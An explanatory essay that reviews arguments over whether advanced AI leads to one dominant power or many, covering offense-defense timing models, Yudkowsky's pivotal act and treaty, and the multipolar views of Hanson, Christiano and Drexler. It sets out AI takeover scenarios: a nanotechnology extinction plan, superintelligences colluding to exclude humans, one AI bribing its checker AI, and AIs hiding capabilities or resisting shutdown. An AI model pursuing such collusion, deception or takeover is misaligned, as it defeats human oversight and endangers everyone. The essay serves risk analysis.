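# Offense-defense assumptions in arguments over unipolar and multipolar AI futures

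## What the offense-defense balance is and why it matters for one AI or many

People who expect AI to become far more capable than humans disagree about how many powers will be left once it does. Some expect a unipolar outcome, in which one AI, state or coalition has lasting control over all others. Others expect a multipolar outcome, in which several independent powers persist and none can overrule the rest. Much of the disagreement depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how hard successful attack is compared with successful defense, given the technology of the time. If attack is easy, the first AI able to attack might remove every rival, but if defense is easy, AIs of similar strength might keep one another in check for a long time.

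Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thinks offense beats defense. He concludes that someone must carry out a pivotal act, a single large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Economist Robin Hanson, alignment researcher Paul Christiano, nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin each defend a version of the multipolar view. In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, Cullen O'Keefe calls the balance a crux for how pessimistic to be about humanity's chances of defending itself against a misaligned AI.

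### One power or many

The strongest kind of unipolar outcome is a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. States could also form a singleton by agreement, without conquest.

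Conquest requires a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to defeat all rivals together. Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading guide to the book, Katja Grace (2014) points out that an AI could outperform all of humanity without giving anyone this advantage, if its copies work for different owners with different aims. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

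Whether anyone gets such a lead depends partly on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Takeoff is local if one project pulls far ahead of the world. Bostrom estimates that in past technology races, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A takeoff lasting weeks could therefore end before the second project began its own. The same head start would matter much less if takeoff lasted decades.

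The number of powers also matters for safety, though people disagree about whether more is safer. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, in their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, tentatively prefer a multipolar outcome. Suppose each new superintelligence has a ten percent chance of sharing human values. If one defeats all the others, humanity has a ten percent chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and humans may keep some influence as members of a coalition. This argument works only if the chances are roughly independent. If every developer uses the same flawed training method, all the AIs may turn out badly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that lasting war among AIs could kill humans as bystanders.

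Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that humans could lose power to many competing AIs just as permanently as to one. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are powerless beside us even though no single human institution rules the world.

### The objection that no single balance exists

The offense-defense balance is a concept from security studies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines it as the comparative investment each side needs for victory. Security scholars usually predict that war becomes more likely when offense has the advantage. Offense dominance is the extreme case, in which technology allows an attacker to beat a defender with equal or greater resources.

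Even within security studies, scholars have never agreed on how to measure the offense-defense balance. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, reviewed two decades of argument and concluded that scholars should stop trying to define a single balance. Different balances may exist for the whole world, for a region and for a pair of states. Some scholars count only technology, while others add geography, doctrine, alliances and the popularity of governments. Critics object that the broader definition includes everything that decides a war.

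An essay on the blog The Course Correct makes the same objection about AI and biotechnology, using an example with invented countries and prices. Suppose one country must spend three times as much to seize half of its mountainous neighbor as the neighbor spends to stop it, a ratio of 3:1 in favor of defense. If the attacker wants the whole country, the defenders have to spread out, and the ratio might fall to 1:1. If the neighbor attacks instead, it might need to spend only a sixth of what the first country spends on defense, a ratio of 1:6. The ratio changes with the attacker's goal and with which country attacks, even though the countries and their weapons stay the same.

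The offense-defense balance also depends on how much both sides invest. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both models, additional investment by the two sides favors the attacker when investment is low and the defender once it is high enough. For example, if attacker and defender each have the resources to find one flaw in a large program, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker gets in. If both invest enough to find nearly all the flaws, the defender can patch almost any flaw the attacker might use.

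Evidence from current AI shows that the offense-defense balance depends on the setting. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in contests where they attacked and defended live systems and lost points for downtime. When a defense had to keep services available to count as successful, the difference between the attackers' success rate and the defenders' was not statistically significant. But the contests left out the slow patching that makes real organizations such as hospitals easy targets. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) draws on Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of international security, to argue that the cyber balance depends on what it costs to build and manage a capable organization, and that those costs fall unevenly. A large bank and a small clinic can therefore face different balances even if they run the same software. The balance may also be different in biology. The *International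 AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage there and that AI may increase it.

The claim that "AI favors offense" is too vague to be true or false until someone specifies the weapon, the target, the goal and the level of spending. This vagueness doesn't defeat the argument over one AI or many, which depends on a narrower question than the balance for all technology. The question is whether an AI that is ready to attack can disable its rivals before their defenses are in place.

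### A model of who is ready first

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn that narrower question into arithmetic. Their simplest model has two AIs, a leader and a laggard, each of which wants power and can plan strategically. Three lengths of time decide the outcome:

- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defense time (DT) is how long it needs to plan and put in place a defense.
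- Lag time (LT) is how far the laggard's takeoff starts behind the leader's.

An attack permanently disables its target if the target has no defense yet, and fails otherwise. Counting from when the leader finishes takeoff, the leader can strike at time AT. The laggard finishes takeoff LT later and then needs DT to defend itself, so the leader's attack succeeds if AT < DT + LT. The laggard can strike at LT + AT, and the leader can have a defense ready at DT, so the laggard's attack succeeds if LT + AT < DT.

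The table gives three sets of figures, in months, that can lead to different outcomes. It assumes that the side under attack started building its defense as soon as it could.

| AT | DT | LT | Leader's attack vs. laggard's defense | Laggard's attack vs. leader's defense | Who can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 3 | month 12 vs. month 7 | month 15 vs. month 4 | neither |
| 12 | 4 | 10 | month 12 vs. month 14 | month 22 vs. month 4 | the leader |
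| 2 | 8 | 3 | month 2 vs. month 11 | month 5 vs. month 8 | whichever strikes first |

In the first case, a defense takes a third as long to build as an attack, the lag is short, and both AIs survive. In the second, the technology is the same, but the laggard starts so late that the leader attacks two months before the laggard's defense is ready. The outcome is unipolar without offense dominance, so someone who expects a large enough lead can expect a single winner without believing that attack is easier than defense.

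In the third case, attack is much faster than defense, and either AI can destroy the other. The leader can strike first, at month 2, and wins if it does. If it builds a defense instead, the laggard can strike at month 5, three months before the defense is finished. Offense dominance therefore favors whichever AI strikes first, which may be the laggard if the leader delays.

Neither side can win if attack takes longer than defense by more than the lag between the two projects, and both can if defense takes longer than attack by more than the lag. Otherwise, only the leader can win. This is true even when offense has a mild advantage. With an attack time of 6 months, a defense time of 8 and a lag of 3, the laggard's attack arrives at month 9, one month after the leader's defense is ready. The dangerous race to strike first therefore requires an offensive advantage larger than the lag, so a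 smaller advantage is enough when the projects are closer together.

The lag also explains an odd result in the draft. If attack takes 100 units of time, defense takes 50 and the lag is 51, the leader wins, because its attack finishes at 100 and the laggard's defense at 101. If both AIs' resources are then restricted so that attack and defense each take 50% longer, the attack finishes at 150 and the defense at 126, so the laggard survives. The restriction helps the laggard because defense was already quicker than attack. If attack is quicker, no such restriction can save the laggard, however severe it is.

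Nobody knows the real values, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work with probabilities. In one illustration, the lag is probably months, while attack and defense take days. Adding up the probabilities of the orderings in which the leader is certain to win gives at least a 92 percent chance of a unipolar outcome. That figure follows almost entirely from the assumed lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also argue provisionally that defense will take longer than attack, though the support is thin. It comes from cybersecurity research on small investments, but superintelligent AIs fighting for survival might invest enough to reach the range where Garfinkel and Dafoe expect more investment to favor defense.

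Takeoff time does not affect the model's results because it is the same for both AIs. This seems to contradict Bostrom, who argues that a faster takeoff widens the leader's advantage. The difference arises because the model assumes that an AI gains the ability to attack all at once, at the end of takeoff, so being further along does not make it stronger. The paper accepts that the shape of takeoff would matter if the chance of a successful attack depended on relative capability.

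### What the timing leaves out

The simple model's largest omission is retaliation. It assumes that a failed attack does the attacker no harm and that a successful one leaves nobody to hit back. Lynn-Jones reports that most offense-defense theorists think nuclear weapons favor defense, because a state that attacks a country with a protected arsenal is likely to be destroyed itself. On timing alone, the superpowers would have belonged in the third case, where whoever fires first wins, because a missile arrives in under an hour and no country has a reliable shield. Whether AIs could have anything like a protected arsenal is an open question.

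Later versions of the model add a penalty for a failed attack, which might include lost trade or reprisals. Each AI weighs this penalty against the value of winning and its chance of doing so. The leader would probably still attack unless the penalty were substantial. In the model, an AI that is unsure whether it is the leader has more reason to defend, since a rival may already be ahead.

Bargaining gets less attention. Both sides lose something by fighting, so two rational opponents should usually prefer a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply, following the political scientist James Fearon, that deals fail when the parties can hide their strength or cannot commit to keeping their word. A laggard that makes concessions may only become easier to destroy later. This is plausible for the AIs they describe, but it depends on those AIs being unable to make binding promises, and developers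 might be able to build AIs that can.

The simple model also has no third parties, and so no alliances. In the extended version, each additional rival makes a single winner less likely, because the attacker must divide its resources among more targets and reach each of them in time. Alliances could favor either offense or defense. Stephen Van Evera, whose list of factors Lynn-Jones summarizes, holds that neutral states help defense when they join the weaker side and offense when they join the stronger.

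However, having more parties may make war more likely. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) had language models choose in each round between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. Moving to a multipolar game raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points over the baseline. Part of the increase may simply reflect that more players could attack. This result is compatible with the draft's, because wars can be frequent even in a world that is hard to conquer.

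Rivals might also attack before the leader's takeoff is over. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that China would not stand by while the United States built superintelligence in a desert compound within view of satellites and range of missiles. The timing model assumes that nobody can attack until its own takeoff is over, so a laggard with ordinary weapons cannot stop the leader early. The model also covers only fights between AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that it fits a conflict between an AI and humanity, which has no takeoff of its own and which an AI would probably have to defeat in something closer to a conventional war.

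## Yudkowsky's case that attack wins and someone must act first

Yudkowsky's argument starts with a conflict between an AI and humanity, which he expects humanity to lose almost at once. He made this case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to think that advanced AI will kill everyone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly everything humans can. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, hosts a later edition of the list on its website.

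### From a cheap attack to a pivotal act

Yudkowsky's argument begins with a cheap, sudden attack. His example uses nanotechnology, or machines the size of molecules. An AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone who does not know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds bacteria-like machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air. These spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment.

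Yudkowsky calls this plan a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so a flaw in it would not refute him. But nobody has built such a factory. The list cites earlier analysis of what nanotechnology could physically achieve, but does not show how an AI would design it without long experiments.

Yudkowsky writes that two years after the leading project can destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. He argues that AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups could build a dangerous AI. Even if every major power held back, this would only delay the problem unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. A careful project also cannot solve the problem by building a weak, safe system, because somebody else will build a stronger one.

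Yudkowsky concludes that while only one or a few projects have AGI, one of them must use it for a pivotal act. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run most AI. He offers this as a mild overestimate of the power required and doesn't advocate it. He chose it partly because every real candidate he knows of is too politically unacceptable to propose.

He also denies that a weak AI could do the job, because humans could probably already perform any act easy enough for a harmless AI. An AI able to hunt down every GPU could also build nanotechnology, and humans could not check its plan beforehand because the plan would rely on facts they don't know. In his view, the project must therefore align the AI on the first attempt, at a level of ability where failure kills everyone. He sets a low standard for success and would accept an AI that completed the act with less than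 a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

### Why many AIs would not protect humans

In points 34 and 35 of the list, Yudkowsky expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. They could make deals by reasoning about each other's code, which humans can't do reliably. He therefore doesn't claim that offense dominance would make AIs fight until only one is left.

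In his example, one AI designs nanotechnology and another checks the design for danger. The designer's secret goal is to fill the universe with staples, and the checker's is to fill it with paperclips. The designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its design. If the checker can verify this commitment, it approves the design, and the humans get no protection from having set the two AIs against each other.

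This argument doesn't depend on offense dominance. Even if defense were easy, twenty AIs might be safe from one another and still take everything from humans. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the worry in political terms, suggesting that AIs might have checks and balances among themselves while acting toward humans like an unchecked government.

Paul Christiano disputes the mechanism in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expects early AIs to be too messy for other AIs to read their code, so they would have to judge one another by behavior, as humans do. He also argues that developers need not rely on what the AIs want, because they can train an AI to find compelling objections to another AI's proposals and keep adjusting it until it does. Yudkowsky's argument requires both that the AIs would collude and that this training would fail to stop them. Christiano's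 first reply covers only early AIs, though, and gives no reason to think that much later ones couldn't make such deals.

### Which assumptions carry the case

In the nanotechnology story, a superintelligence beats humans who don't know they are in a war, so the story doesn't show that attack beats defense when both sides have superintelligence. That stronger claim matters for a case that Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), a public discussion that followed a series of debates between Yudkowsky and other researchers. Byrnes asked whether a misaligned AI, built by accident in one secret military lab, could defeat all the others if almost everyone else had helpful, aligned AIs.

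Byrnes understood Yudkowsky to believe that attack beats defense, because nothing defends against self-replicating nanomachines. Byrnes himself thought either could have the advantage. If attack doesn't beat defense, aligned AIs could contain a dangerous one after it appeared, and nobody would have to prevent every such AI from being built.

Yudkowsky's case depends more on the difficulty of alignment than on offense dominance. If alignment were easy, most of the five later projects would build safe AIs, and there would be few attackers. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, described roughly this future in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* thread: researchers find an alignment method that is easy to apply, almost everyone uses it, and regulators stop the few who don't. Shah expected Yudkowsky to reply that this would count as a pivotal act, achieved through a magical method that nobody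 will find in time. Shah agreed with Byrnes that the offense-defense balance was a real point of disagreement, but thought the difficulty of alignment was a bigger one. Yudkowsky's list has the same emphasis, since points 10 to 33 are almost entirely about why alignment is hard.

In Yudkowsky's argument, fast takeoff removes the warning that a slower rise would give, and it can break many safety measures at once. He compares this with human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. That selection worked for tens of thousands of years, until a late burst of technology gave people contraception. Fast takeoff also makes the pivotal act possible, because the first project has to become strong enough to stop all the others before they catch up. A lead of two years might be plenty.

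The same assumptions support *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. A review in Lawfare concludes that the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

### When waiting to defend would be too late

A pivotal act is preemptive, so it makes sense only if nobody could defeat a dangerous AI once it was running. Whether anyone could depends on the weapons the AI could get. If defenders could just as easily build nanomachines that reliably destroyed the attacker's, the nanotechnology example would no longer justify a pivotal act.

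An attacker could also win without offense dominance if intelligence matters more than resources. Suppose two AIs command fleets of drones, and one AI is 50% smarter than the other. The less intelligent AI might make up the difference with a few more drones. In that case, humans and their aligned AIs would be fairly safe, because they would start with most of the world's factories and computers. But if no realistic number of drones were enough, even a slightly smarter opponent would be deadly.

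A little evidence on this comes from the board game Hex. An anonymous comment in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* thread cites an experiment in which AIs with different amounts of computing power played each other. Over much of the range, an AI needed about twice its opponent's computing power to win two-thirds of the time. The results resembled a lottery in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and whoever draws the highest number wins. In such a lottery, a rogue AI with a hundredth of the defenders' computing power would win about one time in a hundred. This is reassuring if there will only be a few rogue AIs. Hex also gives both players the same kinds of moves, and has nothing like a weapon that takes few resources and ends the game on the first turn.

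How hard a weapon is to build also matters, because it determines whether a ban could work. Nuclear weapons require scarce uranium and a long, complicated program, and only about nine states have them. If people could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, no treaty would hold. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology attack is closer to that hypothetical bomb than to existing nuclear weapons.

Preemption is therefore necessary if some weapon is cheap or easy to hide and also favors either the attacker or the more intelligent side. One such weapon is enough, because the attacker chooses where to fight. Defenders have to hold every front, including those they haven't thought of. With a 90 percent chance of holding each of ten independent fronts, they would have about a 35 percent chance of holding all ten. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* also argues that an AI can break the whole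 defense by winning in any single domain sufficient for takeover, though it concludes that the overall balance is uncertain.

The weakest-front argument fits ordinary wars poorly. Russia could choose among many ways of attacking Ukraine in 2022 and still failed to conquer it quickly. German submarines nearly cut off Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost. Very few weapons have been enough for total victory. A defender of the argument can answer that Russia could have annihilated Ukraine with nuclear weapons but wanted to rule it. An AI that only wanted humans gone could use weapons that a conqueror would avoid. New technology could also create a weak front later, even if defense had the advantage when the first superintelligent AIs appeared.

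Byrnes had become more pessimistic by later in 2022, when *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argued that good AIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios, partly because of the balance between offense and defense, and partly because people may not trust their own AIs enough to let them do what defense requires. Byrnes thinks that better cybersecurity and global coordination probably won't be enough, and that the remaining options are extreme, such as preventing all AGI by force or relying on friendly AIs that humans could no longer correct.

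### Whether AIs could deter one another

Fear of retaliation might deter attacks even without a defense against them. Rob Bensinger, who then worked at MIRI, argued about this with an anonymous participant in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* thread.

Bensinger argued from physics that one AI can drop nuclear weapons on another, and that nobody can build a shield that withstands the strongest shield-destroying technology. Bensinger allowed that a smarter AI might copy itself to more places, so an attacker would need longer to hit every copy, but held that it still couldn't rely on its defenses and ignore another superintelligence on the same planet. The point about shields is close to true by definition, and it leaves out the resources that attack and defense require. A defender that can hide, or make copies faster than the attacker destroys them, doesn't need an unbreakable shield.

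The anonymous participant replied that nuclear deterrence already lets the United States and Russia share the Earth without such a wall. The participant argued that an AI could protect its ability to retaliate by keeping a trillion copies of itself, each committed to revenge, but conceded that this fails if an attacker can build up its weapons unseen and then destroy every copy at once.

Bensinger answered that nuclear deterrence depends on facts about humans. Governments care about their citizens, and a government that survived a nuclear war would have to fear other countries. An AI might care about nothing on Earth. It could launch backups into space, and its losses here would be tiny compared with the resources the winner could claim in the rest of the universe. If both sides knew who would win, the stronger one would attack. The target could launch backups too, but Bensinger thinks an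 AI that must keep fleeing has lost nearly everything, because it can never stop to gather resources. Humans have no backups, so they could die in a war that both AIs survived.

The participant doubted that either AI would know which would win, since even in the board game Go no computer can examine every line of play. To argue that this uncertainty favors peace, the participant imagined a war in which an AI has a 70 percent chance of losing nothing and a 30 percent chance of losing 99 percent of what it values, while peace would guarantee it 60 percent of what it values. But these figures favor war, which is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 1 = 70.3 on average. Peace is better on average only if the AI's chance of winning is below about 60 percent.

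The example can be repaired. If peace gives each side 60 and the AIs can divide the total of 120 as they like, a split of 80 to 40 leaves both better off than war. Peace between unequal AIs would then depend on whether they could trust each other to honor an unequal deal. The AIs in Yudkowsky's staples example could trust each other this way, which suggests that he and Bensinger imagine different relations among superintelligences, though humans get no share in either case.

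### Objections to a single decisive act

Christiano agrees that AIs could take power abruptly, and that humans would have very little chance of keeping control if someone ran extremely powerful unaligned AIs. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AIs can speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Together, these contributions could greatly reduce the risk without any one of them being decisive.

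This objection depends on a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky expects. Christiano expects AIs to improve themselves gradually, by doing research much as humans do. He thinks that by the time an AI could build deadly nanotechnology, earlier AIs would either have killed humans in more boring ways or have radically advanced science. If he is right, a lone AI with an overwhelming weapon would never face a world like today's.

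Christiano also objects on political grounds. An AI lab that could take away everyone's powerful computers would have a decisive strategic advantage and could dictate a new world order. States would correctly see the plan as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret, and how strongly governments would respond. Someone would need extreme confidence that ordinary policy work will fail before preferring this plan. This objection holds even if Yudkowsky is right about nanotechnology, because governments could attack the lab before its AI was ready.

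*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* adds that in a fairly slow takeoff, the first AGI probably couldn't melt the world's GPUs. It would instead have to hack into rival projects to sabotage them, and then monitor everyone to prevent new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try.

### The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose

By 2025 Yudkowsky was asking governments, and no longer an AI lab, to act. His book with Soares calls for an international ban on developing superintelligence. In 2023 MIRI had already adopted the goal of an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, according to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI (2026) was still arguing for such an agreement that May.

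The book's online supplement includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which gives provisional numbers. States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They would also move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities monitored by an international agency. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and that threshold is twice the limit that the book describes as clearly safe.

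If a country went ahead anyway, any member state could sabotage, seize or destroy its AI hardware, whether or not that country had signed. Members could use force only as a last resort, after trying measures such as sanctions if time allowed, and could not use it to seize territory or change a regime. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent. They would accept even war if a country escalated, but they expect most leaders to comply once those leaders understand that superintelligence would kill them too.

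The treaty replaces the pivotal act as a plan. States would enforce the halt with inspectors and ordinary weapons, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence first. It also partly answers Christiano's political objection, since governments would hold the power and no private lab would threaten them. Christiano had written in 2022 that a policy success of this kind would be historically unusual, but that its odds were still much better than the odds Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving. However, the treaty keeps the pivotal act's aim and its preemptive logic. It permits attacks on a project before the project has built anything dangerous, because afterward would be too late.

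The halt can work only while building superintelligence takes many advanced chips. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that the world couldn't simply decide not to build AGI, partly because GPUs were everywhere. The supplement's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, however, argues that governments could stop new production of advanced AI chips fairly easily, because so few suppliers can make them. Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips a project needs, perhaps to so few that inspectors couldn't find them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to ban some AI research as well.

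They don't expect the ban to last forever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* proposes using the time to make people smarter through biotechnology, until some are capable enough to build superintelligence safely. Someone would still have to get alignment right on the first try, but the attempt would come decades later and be made by smarter people.

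## The case that many AIs can check one another: Hanson, Christiano, Drexler and Buterin

Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence because he thinks nobody could contain a dangerous one once it existed. Hanson, Christiano, Drexler and Buterin think other AIs might contain it, though none of them argues that defense is always easier than attack. Hanson expects no project to get far enough ahead to conquer the rest. Christiano hopes that humans with aligned AIs will start with most of the world's resources and keep them. Drexler thinks great powers could use AI to build defenses on a scale that makes attack pointless, and Buterin wants people to start building such defenses now.

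### Innovations that spread

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world. Yudkowsky thought it could. Hanson replied that growth comes from many small innovations, most of which leak to competitors or reach them through trade. A project that is ahead in one respect still depends on others for parts, ideas and tools, so it tends to grow along with the world economy. Although the earliest humans displaced their nearest relatives almost completely, the Industrial Revolution began in Britain and enriched other countries too.

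Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools for making better tools, keeps them to itself, and plans to eventually take over the economy. Few investors would believe such a plan. Hanson's nearest real example was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse in the 1960s and wanted his team to use its tools to build better ones. The team was years ahead of its time, but its lead didn't keep growing, and other companies made fortunes from its ideas. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had improved only a small part of the work because the researchers' brains stayed the same, a limit that wouldn't apply to an AI that could redesign its own thinking.

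The debate resumed in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games and overtook earlier champion programs within days. The sudden jump fit Yudkowsky's view, and he took it as evidence that a good algorithm can quickly outdo centuries of accumulated human knowledge. But the method also spread, as Hanson would predict. DeepMind published it, and within seven months Facebook had an open-source program that was beating professionals.

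But small leads don't guarantee peace. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's timing model, close rivals have the most reason to strike first if attack is much faster than defense. Hanson's argument therefore also depends on law, property and trade to make attack unattractive. He argued in 2008 that minds much faster than ours would leave humans alone mainly because exterminating us would threaten the institutions that kept the peace among those minds. This protection is limited, because institutions have often secured the property of some groups while dispossessing others, and Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to cooperate in this selective way.

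Hanson's post "Total Tech Wars" (2008) warned that expecting a fight to the finish helps to cause one. Any new technology makes some people richer than others, so anyone can describe it as a race or a war. If one powerful group believes that its rivals want total victory, it will stop sharing, suppress dissent and turn its gains into weapons, and its rivals will then have good reason to do the same. Hanson allowed that evidence of hostile plans might force a country to treat a technology as a total war. But he thought people should not take loose talk about total war as such evidence, or talk in ways that others could reasonably take as a sign of hostile plans. The same reasoning counts against a project announcing that it will carry out a pivotal act.

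Hanson restated his view in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, arguing that the takeover story requires a chain of unlikely events. One system must find a way to improve itself that is far better than everyone else's, the improvement must continue across many tasks and orders of magnitude, the system's goals must turn against humans, and its owners must fail to notice. He proposed making developers legally liable for harm their AIs cause, with extra damages for each warning sign involved, such as deception or an AI's struggle with its owners for control. Liability can discipline developers only if smaller accidents come before one so severe that no court is left to award damages.

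### Copying the attacker's strategy

Christiano considers a world in which unaligned AIs control 1% of the resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AIs. If every group gains influence as effectively as those AIs do, then by symmetry each should end up with the same share on average, and humans should keep 99% of the influence over the long-run future.

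In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) presents this argument, which he takes from the researcher Jessica Taylor. It depends on the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains as much flexible influence, which they can later use for whatever they decide they want. The name comes from proofs about games such as Hex, in which the second player can't have a sure way to win because the first player could adopt it.

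The premise requires competitive alignment, the ability to build AIs that serve human interests and are as capable as the strongest AIs that do not. Without it, unaligned AIs would think better than any AI humans could safely use. Christiano lists ten other ways the premise could fail, and the most important in a war is that humans are fragile. An unaligned AI could threaten to release a pathogen or make the air unbreathable. Humans could copy the weapon, but even 99 copies would not harm machines. Taylor's argument also assumes that the players divide a fixed total. But an attacker with 1% of the resources might be able to destroy most of what the others have, or extort them by threatening to.

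Humans may also choose bad strategies. The AI safety writer Wei Dai objected in the comments that an AI which defers to its user will repeat the user's mistakes, and that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that the user needn't understand the strategy. The user could just tell the AI to gain resources and leave the user in control of them, and the AI would work out how. But Christiano accepted that many people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. Wei Dai also pointed out that if the premise is too hard to make true, it would make more sense to seek an advantage large enough to prevent unaligned AIs from arising, or to get the world's governments to prevent them.

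Christiano's other reason for optimism is that each generation of AI will arrive in a world where slightly weaker AIs have already reduced the "free energy", his term for the easy gains still available. Today an AI far better than any human at hacking would find flaws in almost every computer. If companies had spent the previous year patching everything that last year's AI could find, only the harder flaws would be left. The same would be true of profitable trades, unguarded laboratories and cheap weapons. A dangerous AI could still get around this by hiding its abilities until it is strong enough to win. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* replies that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, which selects against any AI that holds back.

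In an online exchange with Christiano, Rob Bensinger objected that matching the capability of unaligned AIs doesn't solve the problem "when attackers are advantaged". He thought that even if people could build aligned AIs exactly as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones five years after the first AGI, they would still have to carry out a pivotal act at once or die.

Christiano accepted much of the premise. He expects the world to become gradually more vulnerable to terrorism as technology advances, and thinks that once competitive alignment exists, malicious humans will be a larger part of the problem than misaligned AIs. He expects societies to respond by building protective technology, first against engineered diseases, and by restricting access to dangerous technology through laws and treaties. Where no narrow restriction could work, they would need stronger general agreements and perhaps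 a strong world government, which he thinks will eventually form. So he doesn't predict that a multipolar world will last forever. He and Bensinger may even expect similar outcomes, but Christiano thinks ordinary politics is a more likely route to world government than an AI lab seizing power.

He also thinks there will be time for this, measured by how much thinking and work gets done. Once AIs do most of the research, five calendar years might bring millennia of progress, including progress on defense and diplomacy. This helps only with problems that thinking can solve. Factories and ventilation systems still take calendar time to build, and human legislators don't think any faster. Attackers also get the extra thinking time, and if takeoff is local, one unaligned AI could make all that progress alone.

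### Superintelligence as a set of services

Bensinger and Christiano both picture AIs that could fight a war for their own ends. Drexler doubts that superintelligence has to take this form. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes Comprehensive AI Services, a model in which a growing collection of systems, each doing bounded work, together become superhuman at every task. Some of these systems design new services, so AI can speed up its own development without any single system rewriting itself.

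A later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, compares this to the way institutions send spacecraft to the Moon. Several AIs would propose competing plans, and others would criticize them. Humans would choose among the plans, specialized systems would carry out tasks with fixed budgets, and monitors would report problems. Nobody in such an organization needs to understand or control all of it.

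Drexler argues that collusion among these systems would be fragile, because developers can give them opposing roles, train them differently, and limit how they communicate. The bribe in Yudkowsky's staples-and-paperclips example would then fail, because a reviewer whose only task is to finish its report would gain nothing from being offered half the universe. The dispute is therefore about whether training produces AIs with lasting goals of their own. Drexler agrees that an AI pursuing an unlimited goal would probably seek resources and resist shutdown, but he thinks such goals come from design choices and that high intelligence doesn't require them.

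Even if Drexler is right, someone could choose to build an agent with unlimited goals, such as a person who wants to get rich and builds an AI to make money by any means it can find. Drexler acknowledges that AI services could help people build dangerous agents and could empower bad actors. He answers, much as Christiano does, that such an agent would probably appear in a world that already had superintelligent-level capabilities, so it would have no monopoly on them.

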